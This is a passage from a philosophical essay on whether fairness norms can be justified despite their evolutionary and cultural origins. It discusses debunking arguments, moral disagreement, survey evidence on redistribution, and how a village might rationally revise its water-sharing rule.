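The value of cooperation also doesn't establish that a particular division is fair. In the bargaining models, equal shares and double shares for men both let people cooperate without wasting any cake. If cooperation makes fairness judgments true, it supports both conventions equally well. Enoch's argument may explain how we could have roughly correct beliefs about the value of staying alive, but it would need another premise about fairness to favour Yancy over a defender of double shares.

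In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) offers a different defence of realism. He argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. He concludes that, either way, Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries realists already had about how anyone knows moral truths, though those worries would remain even if he is right.

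### If our parents taught us to think so

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen grew up in a communist family in working-class Jewish Montreal and remained an uncompromising egalitarian. In *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000), he imagines discovering an identical twin who grew up in a politically moderate home and has no objection to limited inequality. The twin knows no argument that Cohen hasn't heard. Cohen admits that meeting him would shake his confidence in his egalitarianism, and he thinks an imaginary twin should shake it just as much.

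The American preschool trial is close to a real-life version of the twin case. If its effect lasted, some of those children hold their views on equality partly because they were randomly assigned to preschool.

Cohen turns his worry into an argument:

1. It isn't rational to believe one thing instead of a rival when you know that you lack good reason to prefer it.
2. You lack good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than other people's grounds for the rival.
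3. People can often see that their upbringing, and not better grounds, explains why they believe one thing instead of the rival.
4. So it is irrational for them to go on believing it.

This threatens a belief learned at home only when neither side can honestly say that its grounds are better. Someone whose parents taught them that the earth is round needn't worry about a twin raised to believe it is flat, because the evidence for a round earth is overwhelming.

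Where people study can also influence their beliefs outside politics and religion. Cohen studied philosophy at Oxford, where most people accepted a sharp distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. Students of his generation at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, under the influence of the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Cohen had worked hard on Quine's arguments and found them unconvincing, but he suspected that he would have found them convincing if he had studied at Harvard.

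Cohen wasn't sure that his argument was sound, and Martijn Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, contends that it is fallacious. Premise 2 seems too demanding. Two jurors may weigh the evidence carefully and still disagree, and it's not clear that both must give up their verdicts. The argument also gives Cohen no reason to adopt his twin's view, since that view comes from the twin's upbringing too. At most, both should become less certain, which doesn't settle how they should divide a pie if they have to.

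White doubts that the causal history of a belief has much force of its own. In *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mogensen (2016) argues that if a contingent upbringing does count against a belief, it does so because of disagreement. Cohen's twin is as intelligent and well informed as he is but has reached a different conclusion. Cohen might have guessed that his twin had made a mistake somewhere, but their different upbringings take away that excuse.

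Mogensen considers two difficulties for this view and thinks both can be overcome. The first is that people sometimes feel uneasy about an arbitrary background even when nobody seems to disagree with them. The society in which everyone accepts double shares for men looks like such a case. A thoughtful man there might lose confidence after realising that he would have believed in equal shares if he had grown up elsewhere. Perhaps he is troubled by the people who would have disagreed with him if things had gone differently. The second difficulty is that disagreement alone might seem to give people reason for doubt, which would make learning about their background irrelevant.

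DiPaolo (2016) objects to explaining the problem with beliefs we get from our upbringing through disagreement and similar general considerations, and asks instead whether a belief comes from indoctrination. On this view, indoctrination is worse than an unreliable method because it tends to produce false beliefs. This would explain why some upbringings seem more worrying than others. One child may have parents who explain why they share things equally and let the child argue back, while another grows up among servants whose master punishes them for asking why he gets more. Both children may end up with the opinions of the adults around them, but the servants' child has better reason to suspect those opinions.

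Coliva (2025) reports in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge* that philosophers still don't agree on what the contingent origins of a belief show about it.

### The same gap on both sides

The origin of a belief in equality doesn't show whether it is true without a further claim about whether the process that produced it was likely to produce true beliefs. This applies both when people treat an innate preference for equality as a point in its favour and when they treat a cultural origin as a point against it.

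| Where the belief came from | What would support it | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Selection favoured people who noticed something that really does matter to fairness | Selection favoured the belief only because it was useful |
| Upbringing | The society had tested the norm against objections, including those of people who lost by it | Adults would have taught the norm however bad it was |
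| Economic change | New work brought people into contact with those they had wrongly looked down on | The change simply rewarded people for holding the belief |

We need some idea of what matters to fairness before we can fill in the middle column, so it is hard to prove a fairness belief from its history alone. The right-hand column is a little easier, because we can sometimes show that a process would have produced the belief regardless of the evidence. Even then, the belief may have other support. Korsgaard's worry that believers in Morris's theory would stop valuing equality is about what they would do, and they might be wrong to stop.

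Hierarchical beliefs have no better a history than egalitarian ones. If Boehm is right, they too draw on an inborn tendency, and societies have taught rank at least as energetically as equality. An argument that discredits every belief with an evolutionary or cultural cause discredits both sides equally. A debunker who wants to favour one side needs a reason to think its history is better.

### Peter Singer's case for impartial reasoning

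The philosopher Peter Singer, in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), thinks that some moral beliefs have more trustworthy origins than others. He draws on brain-imaging research by the psychologist Joshua Greene into cases where one death would save five people from a runaway trolley. Most people approve of flipping a switch to divert the trolley onto one person, but not of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it. Pushing someone arouses a stronger emotional reaction, which Singer attributes to our ancestors being able to harm each other only at close range. He doubts that an intuition with this origin should count against a moral theory. He thinks the judgment that five deaths are worse than one rests on reason instead.

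Applied to fairness, Singer's approach would mean distrusting our urges to favour relatives, punish cheats or give more to our own group, and asking which division would do the most good if everyone's interests counted equally. But it wouldn't clearly support Yancy. The feeling that everyone should get a third could also be left over from life in small groups of foragers, and if Zaire is much hungrier than the others, impartial reasoning might support giving Zaire more. Singer's approach supports treating people's interests equally, which is closer to equal standing than to equal shares.

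de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, use the same idea to answer Street. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick found it just as rational to pursue one's own good as to pursue everyone's, and never resolved the conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer point out that selection would obviously favour self-interest and care for one's family, but not an equal concern for strangers. So evolution gives us a reason to distrust the first two and no reason to distrust the last. Humans may have evolved reason because it helped them survive, and then used it to discover truths that don't help them survive, as they did in advanced mathematics.

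But fairness to strangers was useful too, if Henrich and colleagues are right that it helped large societies grow. It would have helped them whether or not the norms were true. Someone who explains away loyalty to kin by its usefulness can hardly ignore that the same explanation may apply to impartiality.

Guy Kahane raises another problem in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014). To act on impartial concern, we need to know what is good or bad for people, and the belief that suffering is bad has an obvious evolutionary explanation. If such explanations discredit loyalty to family, they also discredit this belief, leaving us with no basis for deciding what impartial concern should promote. Kahane argues that any defense of the belief about suffering would also defeat the case against partiality.

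Singer's best reply is probably that we know suffering is bad from experiencing it. A person in agony doesn't seem to need a theory to find out that it is bad, but nobody learns this way that a brother's claim is stronger than a stranger's. The reply isn't decisive, because selection would certainly have given us the urge to escape pain, and Street argues that even the badness of pain doesn't support realism. Crisp (2025) revisits the argument in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* and still finds utilitarian reasons more stable than egoistic ones, but he is more sceptical overall, partly because people who are equally well placed to judge disagree.

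Selective debunking works better when it targets a narrower belief and relies on a standard both sides accept. Anténor Firmin's charge against the skull-measuring anthropologists worked this way, because they too claimed to follow the evidence.

### Is the drift towards liberal values evidence?

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2016) argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that the historical spread of liberal values is evidence of moral truth. These values are roughly that all people have equal moral worth and dignity, and that violence and coercion need a good justification. Over the centuries, many societies have abolished slavery, stopped torturing criminals in public and let women vote. Huemer argues that debunkers can't explain why values have so widely moved in this direction, and that the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people are gradually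 discovering this. His argument is nearly the reverse of J. L. Mackie's, which takes the variety of moral codes as evidence against objective values.

Huemer's argument has some force against the idea that genes and culture explain everything. Genes change too slowly to account for a shift in values within a few centuries. Children learning values from their parents explains why values persist, but not why they change or why so many of the changes fit together.

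But the direction of the trend has other possible explanations. Morris would credit fossil fuels, and Hanson would credit wealth. Countries also copied each other, often under pressure from powerful ones, so the countries that abolished slavery didn't all discover independently that it was wrong. If Morris is right, the move to farming also pushed values the other way for thousands of years. Huemer could say that rulers imposed those values by force, but he would then need to show that power and wealth didn't produce the modern ones.

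If the convergence in people's views is evidence for anything, it is evidence for equal standing. It does not look like a drift towards equal shares, given the kibbutz reforms and the popularity of meritocratic views in richer countries, so it leaves open how much a chairman should earn.

The strongest alternative to Huemer's explanation uses Sen's distinction between basic and non-basic judgments. As people stopped believing that some people were naturally inferior, the judgments that depended on that belief would have weakened, even if nobody's basic values had changed. This explains why the changes went in one direction and fit together without requiring moral truths that are independent of us, so Street could accept it. Someone deciding whether to believe in equal standing could also take some encouragement from it, because it means that much of the opposition rested on factual mistakes.

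## What does disagreement about fairness show?

Huemer takes the spread of liberal values as a sign that people are discovering moral truths. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the differences that remain. His "argument from relativity" goes roughly like this:

1. Moral codes differ between societies and periods, and between groups within one complex society.
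2. If there were objective values, people with different codes would be perceiving the same values, and most of them would be perceiving them very badly.
3. It is more plausible that codes differ because people live differently. People approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round.
4. So the differences give us reason to doubt that there are objective values.

People often confuse Mackie's argument from disagreement with the much worse argument that there is no truth about slavery because the ancient Greeks accepted it and we reject it. Enoch (2008) points out in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?* that the Greeks may have been wrong. Mackie knew that scientists disagree too, but he attributed their disagreement to inadequate evidence.

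Even if Mackie is right that people's moral views come from their ways of life, there could still be objective values. A woman who thinks elders should eat first because she grew up serving them first might have grown up with the correct view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), we can conclude at most that moral facts aren't needed to explain why codes differ. That removes one possible reason to believe in moral facts without giving us a reason to reject them.

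A stronger version of the argument adds the premise that careful people could discover moral truths and would tend to agree about them in favourable conditions. If realism and this premise are both true, moral disagreements should mostly fade as people become better informed and think harder, so disagreements that don't fade count against realism. Realists could deny the premise, but few want to defend moral truths that nobody can find. The strength of this argument therefore depends largely on what people who disagree about fairness are disagreeing about.

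### Four kinds of disagreement

| What they disagree about | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Two voters think only hard work deserves more. One thinks the rich worked hard, and the other thinks they were lucky | Ask both about a case with the facts stated. They should now agree |
| How a shared principle applies | Two people think pay should match contribution. One counts hours and the other counts output | Show them other cases they already agree about. At least one should have to change their answer to stay consistent |
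| Who counts as an equal | An Athenian citizen wants power shared equally among citizens but thinks slaves should have none. His critic would include the slaves | Change only who the people are. The two should agree about a pair of citizens and disagree about a citizen and a slave |
| Basic principles or their weights | Yancy wants thirds, and Zaire wants shares to follow hunger | They should still disagree after all the other tests |

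People can disagree about the effects of a policy as well as the causes of inequality. Someone may oppose a tax on the rich only because they think it will leave the poor with less. Different circumstances can also make people who share a principle appear to disagree. If Meristo and Zeidler are right that shares in small communities even out over the years, a Samburu herder and a Swede could both believe in equal shares over a lifetime and still divide today's strawberries differently.

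A disagreement about who counts as an equal may also be factual, if the Athenian excludes slaves only because he thinks they cannot govern. If he would exclude them even believing that they could, his view looks more like one of Sen's basic judgments.

To tell whether people hold different principles or give the same principles different weight, we can change the case gradually. Suppose two people are each asked to divide a bonus between two workers, and both divide it equally when one worker has done 10% more. If one person switches to unequal shares when the gap reaches 50% and the other switches at 100%, they both care about work but give it different weight. Someone who never switches, however large the gap, probably doesn't think work matters to fairness.

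Mackie considered the reply that all societies share some very general principles and differ only in applying them. He thought it only partly successful, because people often judge particular acts without deriving their judgments from a principle.

### How much remains when people agree on the facts?

The 60-country experiment couldn't show which view of fairness each spectator held, because each decided about only one pair of workers. In *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) had each spectator decide about two pairs. In one pair, a lottery had given $4 to one worker and nothing to the other. In the other pair, the $4 had gone to the more productive worker. Spectators could transfer any amount, and the researchers carried out one of the two choices made by every fourth spectator.

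The researchers collected 1,975 responses from Americans between 2020 and 2022, and about 500 people took part twice. Participants counted as egalitarian if they split the money equally both times (11.9%) and as libertarian if they transferred nothing either time (5.3%). Meritocrats (49.7%) split the lottery money equally but transferred less when one worker had earned more. The remaining third fitted none of these definitions.

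The facts were the same for everyone, and nobody had money at stake. In at least 62% of the responses, people divided the lottery winnings exactly in half, but they disagreed much more when one worker had been more productive. Even among the meritocrats, transfers ranged from nothing to $1.50, just short of an equal split. Many of them seem to share a principle but disagree about how much inequality it justifies.

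The survey also asked whether success comes from hard work or from luck and connections, and whether people are poor because they are lazy or because society is unfair. Harrs and Sterba then measured support for policies such as universal health care and expanded unemployment benefits. The table shows how far apart egalitarians and libertarians were on these policies, in standard deviations.

| What the comparison holds fixed | Gap in support for redistribution |
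|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| Age, sex, race, education, income and employment | 0.81 |
| The same, plus beliefs about the causes of inequality | 0.53 |
| The same, plus left-right political views | 0.35 |

Among people with similar backgrounds, about two thirds of the gap remains when they also have similar beliefs about the causes of inequality. The adjustment in the last row probably removes too much of the gap, because people's ideas about fairness help make them left-wing or right-wing.

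Egalitarians and libertarians make up only 17% of the sample. Among the meritocrats, the quarter who most credited luck supported redistribution about as much as egalitarians did, and the quarter who most credited merit opposed it at least as much as libertarians did. Support for redistribution differed by about 1.2 standard deviations between these two groups of meritocrats, more than it did between egalitarians and libertarians. In the whole sample, adding beliefs about luck and merit to a model with background and fairness type raises the share of variation explained from 11.4% to 24.8%. Fairness type alone explains 4.1%.

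Most of the American disagreement about redistribution that these measures capture seems to be about facts, and a smaller part would probably remain if people agreed on the facts. The table may overstate that part, because two survey questions are a crude measure of people's beliefs. It may also understate it, because two choices are a crude measure of fairness type. Among people who took part twice, the gap between fairness types was larger for those classified the same way both times.

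Getting people to agree on the facts may also be hard. Almås and colleagues report evidence that people's beliefs about the sources of inequality are self-serving. If people attribute inequality to luck or merit partly because it suits them, giving both sides the same statistics may not change their views much.

Harrs and Sterba found much the same pattern among 10,366 people in Sweden, Norway, Germany, Czechia and Belgium. The gap between egalitarians and libertarians was 0.55 to 0.74 standard deviations, depending on what the comparison held fixed. The spectators' choices were hypothetical, and the policy questions covered taxes on wealth and inheritances and whether the government should reduce inequality, so the result doesn't depend on one way of asking.

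On both sides of the Atlantic, beliefs about luck mattered about as much for libertarians' policy support as for meritocrats'. This contradicted the prediction that such beliefs shouldn't affect which policies libertarians support, since libertarians accept inequality from luck. Harrs and Sterba suggest that libertarians might think $4 is too little to justify a stranger's interference, or that they might accept a single lottery but object to the luck of being born into a rich family. Either way, some people who seem to reject a basic principle may share it and disagree about when it applies.

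### Are Yancy and Zaire talking about the same thing?

Yudkowsky thinks that people who attach the word "fair" to different standards don't really disagree about fairness. In 1952 the philosopher Richard Hare gave a reason to doubt this. He imagined groups of people who apply the word "good" to quite different things but all use it to commend them. Hare thought that their arguments about what was good would still be disagreements.

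His example works for fairness too. Suppose people on one island call equal shares fair, people on another call shares based on rank fair, and both use the word to settle who gets what and to blame anyone who takes more than their share. If sailors from the two islands salvage a cargo together and each group calls its own way of dividing it fair, it would be strange to tell them that they don't disagree. Hare concluded that moral judgments work more like commands than like descriptions, and two commands can conflict without either being true.

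Realists want to say instead that the sailors have conflicting beliefs about one thing. Richard Boyd, for example, argues that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates how people use it, even if they often misapply it. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons reply that one property might regulate the word on the first island and a different property on the second. Boyd's theory would then imply that the sailors mean different things by the word and their beliefs don't conflict, which is the result he wanted to avoid.

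Another suggestion is that the sailors are arguing about which division the word *should* stand for. This explains why they care, since the label decides who gets the cargo. But it helps realists only if there is a truth about what the word should stand for, and the sailors could have the same trouble with "should". None of this settles whether either side is right, but "they want different things" is too weak a description, because Zaire also claims that the others *ought* to hand over the extra pie.

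### Can anyone establish that a disagreement is basic?

In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a basic moral disagreement between the Hopi of Arizona and white Americans. Hopi children sometimes tied a bird to a string and played with it so roughly that it died, and Brandt's informants saw nothing wrong with this. He searched for a factual belief that might explain the difference, such as that birds feel no pain or are rewarded after death, but found none. He concluded that the two groups had different basic attitudes towards animals.

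Michele Moody-Adams, in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997), doubts that anyone can establish this. Brandt would have had to show that he and the Hopi understood the children's game in the same way, and agreeing that birds feel pain is only a small part of that. She also objects to taking a few informants to represent a whole culture, since people within every culture argue about its practices. In the society Yancy imagined, a visitor who interviewed only men might report that everyone thinks double shares for men are fair.

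Her warning is a good one for anyone who compares national averages, but it doesn't show that basic disagreements are rare. Researchers can't rule out every misunderstanding, but if they look hard for a difference in beliefs and find none, it is reasonable to think a basic disagreement is more likely than before.

According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, the philosopher Mark Alfano thinks that most supposedly fundamental disagreements between cultures come from ignorance of the facts or from giving shared values different weights. Disagreements about weights are no easier to resolve than fundamental ones. Two people who both care about merit and equality can agree on every fact and still never agree about a salary because they weight those values differently.

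John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in 2008 that some moral disagreements would probably survive even ideal conditions. Their main example comes from research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen into why white Southerners in the United States approve of violence in response to insults more often than Northerners do. In one study, employers around the country received letters from an invented job applicant who said he had killed a man in a fight over his fiancée's honour. Southern and western employers replied more sympathetically than northern ones to this applicant, but not to one who had stolen cars.

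Nisbett and Cohen found that white men in the American South are more likely than Northerners to approve of violence in response to an insult. They trace this attitude to settlers from herding regions, such as parts of Scotland, where a man known for violent revenge was less likely to have his cattle stolen. Doris and Plakias argue that Northerners and Southerners don't seem to disagree about any fact that would explain their different judgments.

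*What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?* (2014) makes four objections to the theory about herding and offers another explanation of honour. These objections bear more on where the disagreement came from than on whether it exists, since Southerners could have learned to value honour in some other way. A more serious reply is that perhaps neither side has thought carefully about how its view of insults fits with everything else it believes. Doris and Plakias admit that their conclusion is tentative. Their example is about how to answer an insult, and nobody has done a comparable study of sharing that also checks for other differences in belief.

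Philosophers who have had plenty of time to think about justice still disagree. Cohen and Nozick knew each other's arguments well, yet Cohen remained an egalitarian and Nozick a libertarian. Derek Parfit replied to such evidence that people have practised moral philosophy without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement. It is also unclear what ideal conditions would be like. Some philosophers think they would remove emotion, while others think that anger at a cheat helps us notice unfairness.

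### Several adequate moralities

Even if some disagreements are basic, some views may still be better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, the American Anthropological Association came close to claiming that all views are equally good in 1947, when it declared that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's.

The philosopher David Wong defends a more limited view in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He thinks people developed morality to help them cooperate and live worthwhile lives, and that human nature limits which moralities can do this. For example, people care about themselves as well as others, so a morality that asked some people to keep giving without any return would not last. Every adequate morality therefore needs some norm of reciprocity. People must also be able to justify a morality to those who live under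 it without telling them falsehoods.

Within these limits, Wong thinks more than one morality can be adequate. A kibbutz that gives everyone the same allowance might pass, and so might a town that pays by output and looks after people who can't work. A society that gives men double shares because women are supposedly inferior would fail, since the justification is false. Wong also expects people who understand a rival morality to feel less certain that their own is the only right one, because they can see how a reasonable person might give more weight to a value they share.

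The theory depends on where Wong sets the limits. Wide limits make it hard to criticise a stable hierarchy whose lowest members have learned to accept it. Narrow limits may allow only one morality, which would make the theory more like realism. Someone who thinks equality matters for its own sake may also ask why we should judge a morality by how well people cooperate under it.

### Why realists expect people to disagree

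Enoch thinks that persistent disagreement is compatible with moral truth because it has so many ordinary explanations. Moral questions are complicated, people reason badly, many can't or won't imagine being in somebody else's position, and they have interests at stake. Peter Singer and Peter Unger argue that it is seriously wrong not to give most of our money to famine relief. Even if they are right, it isn't surprising that hardly anyone agrees, because anyone who did would have to give up most of what they own or admit to behaving terribly. Mathematicians usually have much less to lose by accepting a proof, which may be why they disagree less.

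Enoch adds that people's moral views tend to match their interests. It would be surprising, he argues, if slavery had seemed wrong to the American South and acceptable to the North, or if the rich mostly believed in socialism and the poor in libertarianism. If interests distort people's judgment, they probably distort it most on questions about who gets what.

The evidence only partly supports this. In the American survey, people in the highest and lowest income brackets differed by 0.46 standard deviations in their support for redistribution, so interests plausibly matter. But egalitarians and libertarians differed by about 0.85 standard deviations among both richer and poorer respondents. The spectators had nothing to gain and still disagreed about how to reward the better worker. In the kibbutzim, older members who stood to lose from market wages came to support them about as much as others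 did. Realists therefore need some of Enoch's other explanations too.

Some realists say instead that certain moral questions have no definite answer. Enoch is suspicious of this idea. If there is no fact about whether a better worker should get all of a $4 bonus or only $3, then someone sure of $4 and someone sure of $3 are both mistaken, and the realist has to explain two errors rather than one.

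He also points out that how plausible we find the realist's explanation depends on what else we believe. If we already have strong reasons to accept moral truths, ordinary human failings will seem enough to explain disagreement, but without such reasons, Mackie's explanation is simpler. Disagreement can therefore add some weight to a case against realism, but it would be a weak case on its own.

### Disagreeing with someone just as careful

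Even if there is a truth about fairness, disagreement might make us less sure that we have found it. Philosophers call someone your peer on a subject if they are as well informed as you are and reason about it as well. The philosopher David Christensen gives the example of two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and both are usually right. Before they check, each should be much less confident in their own answer.

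Conciliationists think we should respond to every disagreement with a peer in this way. Sarah McGrath (2008) argues that a belief isn't knowledge if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. She applies this to disputed issues such as capital punishment. Many other moral beliefs, such as the belief that pain is bad, are rarely disputed, so her argument doesn't apply to them.

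Her opponents think we can sometimes stand firm. The friends can check their answers with a calculator, but Yancy and Zaire have no similar way to check theirs. To judge whether Zaire is as good a judge of fairness as Yancy, Yancy would have to set aside everything about fairness that they disagree on, and there might be too little left to judge by. Another problem for conciliationism is that some careful philosophers reject it, so by its own standard, its supporters should be less confident in it.

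How much we lower our confidence should depend on the kind of disagreement. If a well-informed friend thinks redistribution costs more than we think it does, we should treat their view as evidence and look for better data. If we share a principle with someone but apply it differently, it makes sense to recheck our reasoning. If the disagreement is about who counts as an equal, it matters whose views we have heard. Agreement among a thousand slave owners shouldn't count as a thousand independent judgments, because they learned the same things and have the same interest.

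Basic disagreements are the hardest case. After talking at length with a thoughtful egalitarian, a meritocrat could reasonably remain confident that luck and work differ in some way that matters, but become much less confident that the better worker should get exactly three quarters. Becoming less confident is different from accepting a compromise. Yancy might come to think that thirds and Zaire's division are equally likely to be fair, without thinking that Xannon's average of the two is fair.

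### Does it matter where the disagreement came from?

If people are born with even a thin idea of fairness, such as that like cases should be treated alike, then people from any two societies probably share a premise. Their disagreements are more likely to be about facts, how the premise applies or who counts as alike, and they have a starting point for argument. But being innate and shared wouldn't make the premise true, just as it wouldn't justify favouring one's own group if people are born doing that too.

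Agreement may not even help realists. In *The Argument from Agreement*, Sauer (2019) argues that if moral facts were independent of our minds, we would expect people to disagree about them a great deal. Sauer claims that people disagree rather little and concludes that there are no such facts. Mackie reached the same conclusion from the claim that moral codes vary widely. They can't both be right about how much people disagree, and the amount alone is weak evidence until we know why people agree or disagree. If evolution would have given people a shared moral premise whether or not it was true, the debunking arguments apply to that premise.

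If people instead learn their fairness norms almost entirely from their society, there is less reason to expect a shared premise. One society could value equality for its own sake and another could value rank for its own sake, and no amount of evidence would bring them to agree. That wouldn't make both right. One society might defend its norm with false claims about women or slaves. Even if neither relied on false claims, Mackie would say that neither norm is objectively correct, Wong would ask whether both are adequate, and Enoch would say that at least one of the societies could be mistaken with no way of finding out.

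## Can a society change its fairness norms for good reasons?

Even if two societies can never find out which of their basic principles is correct, each can change its own norms, and some changes seem better founded than others. A village might start sharing water equally because its members became convinced that nobody had a better claim to it than anyone else. Or it might do so because a conqueror ordered it to, and then get used to the new rule.

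Here, a change in a fairness norm counts as rational if a society's members make it in response to reasons and could still endorse it if they knew how it came about. The conquered village didn't change its norm in response to reasons. Another village might give up equal shares after reading an old deed that grants the water to one family. If the deed is a forgery, the villagers couldn't endorse the change knowing its history, because they would want their old rule back. A rational change can still be a mistake, since people can respond sensibly to misleading evidence.

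A change in fairness norms can be rational even when economic conditions cause it. Debt led the kibbutzim to reconsider equal pay, and if Morris is right, fossil fuels made inherited rank a disadvantage. Neither explanation means that people changed their norms for bad reasons. Members of an indebted kibbutz may see that equal pay is driving away people the kibbutz needs, which is a reason to change it, or they may just be frightened into accepting whatever their creditors want.

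A change that comes from seeing what other people think is harder to classify. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) examines how people's verdicts on everyday moral dilemmas change when they learn others' verdicts but not their reasons. If the others judged independently, their verdict is some evidence. But someone who changes sides only to avoid standing out probably wouldn't endorse the change after realising why they made it.

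### Three ways to change a water rule

Imagine two villages, each with 20 families that share an irrigation channel flowing 60 hours a week. In the ranked village, the ten founding families get four hours each and the ten later families get two. In the equal village, all 20 families get three. Each village is considering switching to the other's system.

New facts could lead either village to change its fairness norm. Suppose people in the ranked village believe that the spring will dry up if the founding families get less than their due. One year a flood breaks the gates, everyone gets three hours of water until the villagers repair them, and the spring keeps flowing. Anyone who supported rank only to protect the spring no longer has a reason to support it.

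The equal village might discover that it loses 15 hours of water a week because nobody has the job of guarding the gates and mending the banks. Each family therefore really gets 2.25 hours. The founding families offer to take charge in return for four hours each. Somebody else suggests appointing two wardens, from any family, who would also get four hours each. If either plan stops the losses, the shares work out like this:

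| Arrangement | Hours for each family in charge | Hours for each other family |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, with losses | Nobody in charge | 2.25 |
| Two wardens from any family | 4 | 2.89 |
| Ten founding families in charge | 4 | 2 |

The wardens would leave everyone with more water, while the founding families' plan would leave the other ten with less than they have now. This gives the village a reason to accept unequal shares, but not inherited rank. For that, it would need evidence that the founders' descendants can do something nobody else can. Claims of this kind have a poor record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary Wollstonecraft answered the claim that women were naturally inferior in 1792, arguing that they seemed weak and obedient because they were raised to be that way.

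Villagers can also change their rule without learning anything new about water, by comparing it with their other judgments. Rawls called this method reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Start with considered judgments, which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain or lose.
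2. Look for general principles that would explain those judgments.
3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise one of them, after considering rival principles and the arguments for them.
4. Continue until the principles and the judgments agree.

Everyone in the ranked village has a stake in its water rule. But the villagers could first judge the equal village's case, much as the spectators judged the earnings of strangers, and then ask whether they would accept the same judgment at home.

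Suppose the ranked village divides grain by the number of mouths in each house during a famine, and punishes thieves from founding families like any others. Its members then have to explain why birth matters for water but not for grain or theft. They might decide that it doesn't matter for water either, or they could make their views consistent by dividing the grain by rank. They should revise whichever judgments they are less sure of after thinking about the arguments, though Rawls considered even the firmest judgments only "provisional fixed points". The equal village faces a similar choice if it gives the midwife an extra loaf. To be consistent, it might give the wardens extra water or stop giving the midwife extra bread.

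The villagers must also avoid arguing in a circle. Elders in the ranked village may say that the founding families deserve more because they are wiser, and point to their prosperity as proof. But those families are prosperous partly because they get twice as much water. The philosopher Norman Daniels, who further developed Rawls's method, requires the background theories behind a principle to have some independent support.

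In the 1750s, Rousseau accused defenders of hierarchy of a similar error. He said they mistook inequalities that society had produced for natural differences, then used them to justify that society. Yet he thought that nature put men above women. Wollstonecraft replied that this was inconsistent, because he had explained how the powerful make inequality look natural but failed to notice men doing the same thing to women.

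Rawls suggested leaving out judgments that people make hesitantly, which could make it harder to question an established norm. A family that has always had two hours of water may have only a faint sense that something is wrong. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull towards equality but isn't confident about it. Leaving out that judgment would remove what is most likely to change this person's mind.

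Some people in the ranked village might still insist that founding families should get more water because they are founding families. This is a basic judgment in Sen's sense, one its holder would keep whatever the facts turned out to be. But it can conflict with something else the holder values. A founder whose daughter marries into a later family may find that his belief in rank conflicts with what he thinks she deserves, and that he cares more about her than about rank.

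The philosopher Michael DePaul thinks reflective equilibrium allows even a complete conversion, such as coming to accept the worldview of Marx or Nietzsche. A village that accepted Marx's worldview would probably move away from rank, while one that accepted Nietzsche's might move toward it, because Nietzsche despised equality.

A good reason isn't always enough to change a norm. In the bargaining models, the first people to hold out for half did worse until enough others joined them. The later families may therefore need to agree among themselves before any of them can safely demand three hours.

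### How much depends on where fairness comes from?

| Route | If humans share an inborn core of fairness | If people learn all their fairness norms |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | Works, and people everywhere probably agree on some of the facts that matter | Works wherever a norm depends on factual beliefs |
| Consistency | People from different societies start with some of the same judgments | Each society can correct itself, but two societies may end up with different consistent views |
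| Giving up a basic principle | People can drop a learned principle that conflicts with the core, but perhaps not the core itself | Possible only if people already care about something that counts against the principle |

An inborn core might also limit which norms can last. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls calls a conception of justice stable if people who grow up under it come to want to act justly, and want it strongly enough to resist most temptations to act unjustly. He thinks this desire develops through reciprocity. Children come to love parents who clearly love them, and people later become attached to institutions that clearly work for their good. The later families in the ranked village have less reason to become attached to its institutions, so the village might have to spend more on guards.

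But ranked societies have lasted for centuries, so the limit can't be very strict. Force can keep a norm in place, and people can wrongly believe that a hierarchy serves them. The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005) remarks in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* that whether citizens' moral feelings hold a society together is a question for history or sociology. Inborn tendencies could also make equality harder to keep. If Boehm is right that humans inherited a tendency to dominate, the equal village will need ways to restrain ambitious people.

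If people learn all their norms, another argument by Williams seems to rule out giving up a basic principle for a reason. In *Internal and external reasons*, he argues that someone has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about. His example is Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. His family may say that he has a reason to join even though no reasoning could take him from what he cares about to a desire to join, but Williams thinks it very plausible that all such claims are false.

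People who learned as children to value rank for its own sake might be in Owen's position. Visitors from the equal village who tell them they have a reason to share equally may be making the same mistake as Owen's family.

However, Williams thinks people's reasons depend on more than what they happen to want. A man who wants gin has no reason to drink from a bottle of petrol, even if he thinks it's gin. Similarly, villagers who support rank only to keep the spring flowing have no reason to support it if the spring would flow anyway. People's motives also include loyalties and emotional reactions, which can conflict with each other. Imagining a situation more vividly can create new desires or remove old ones.

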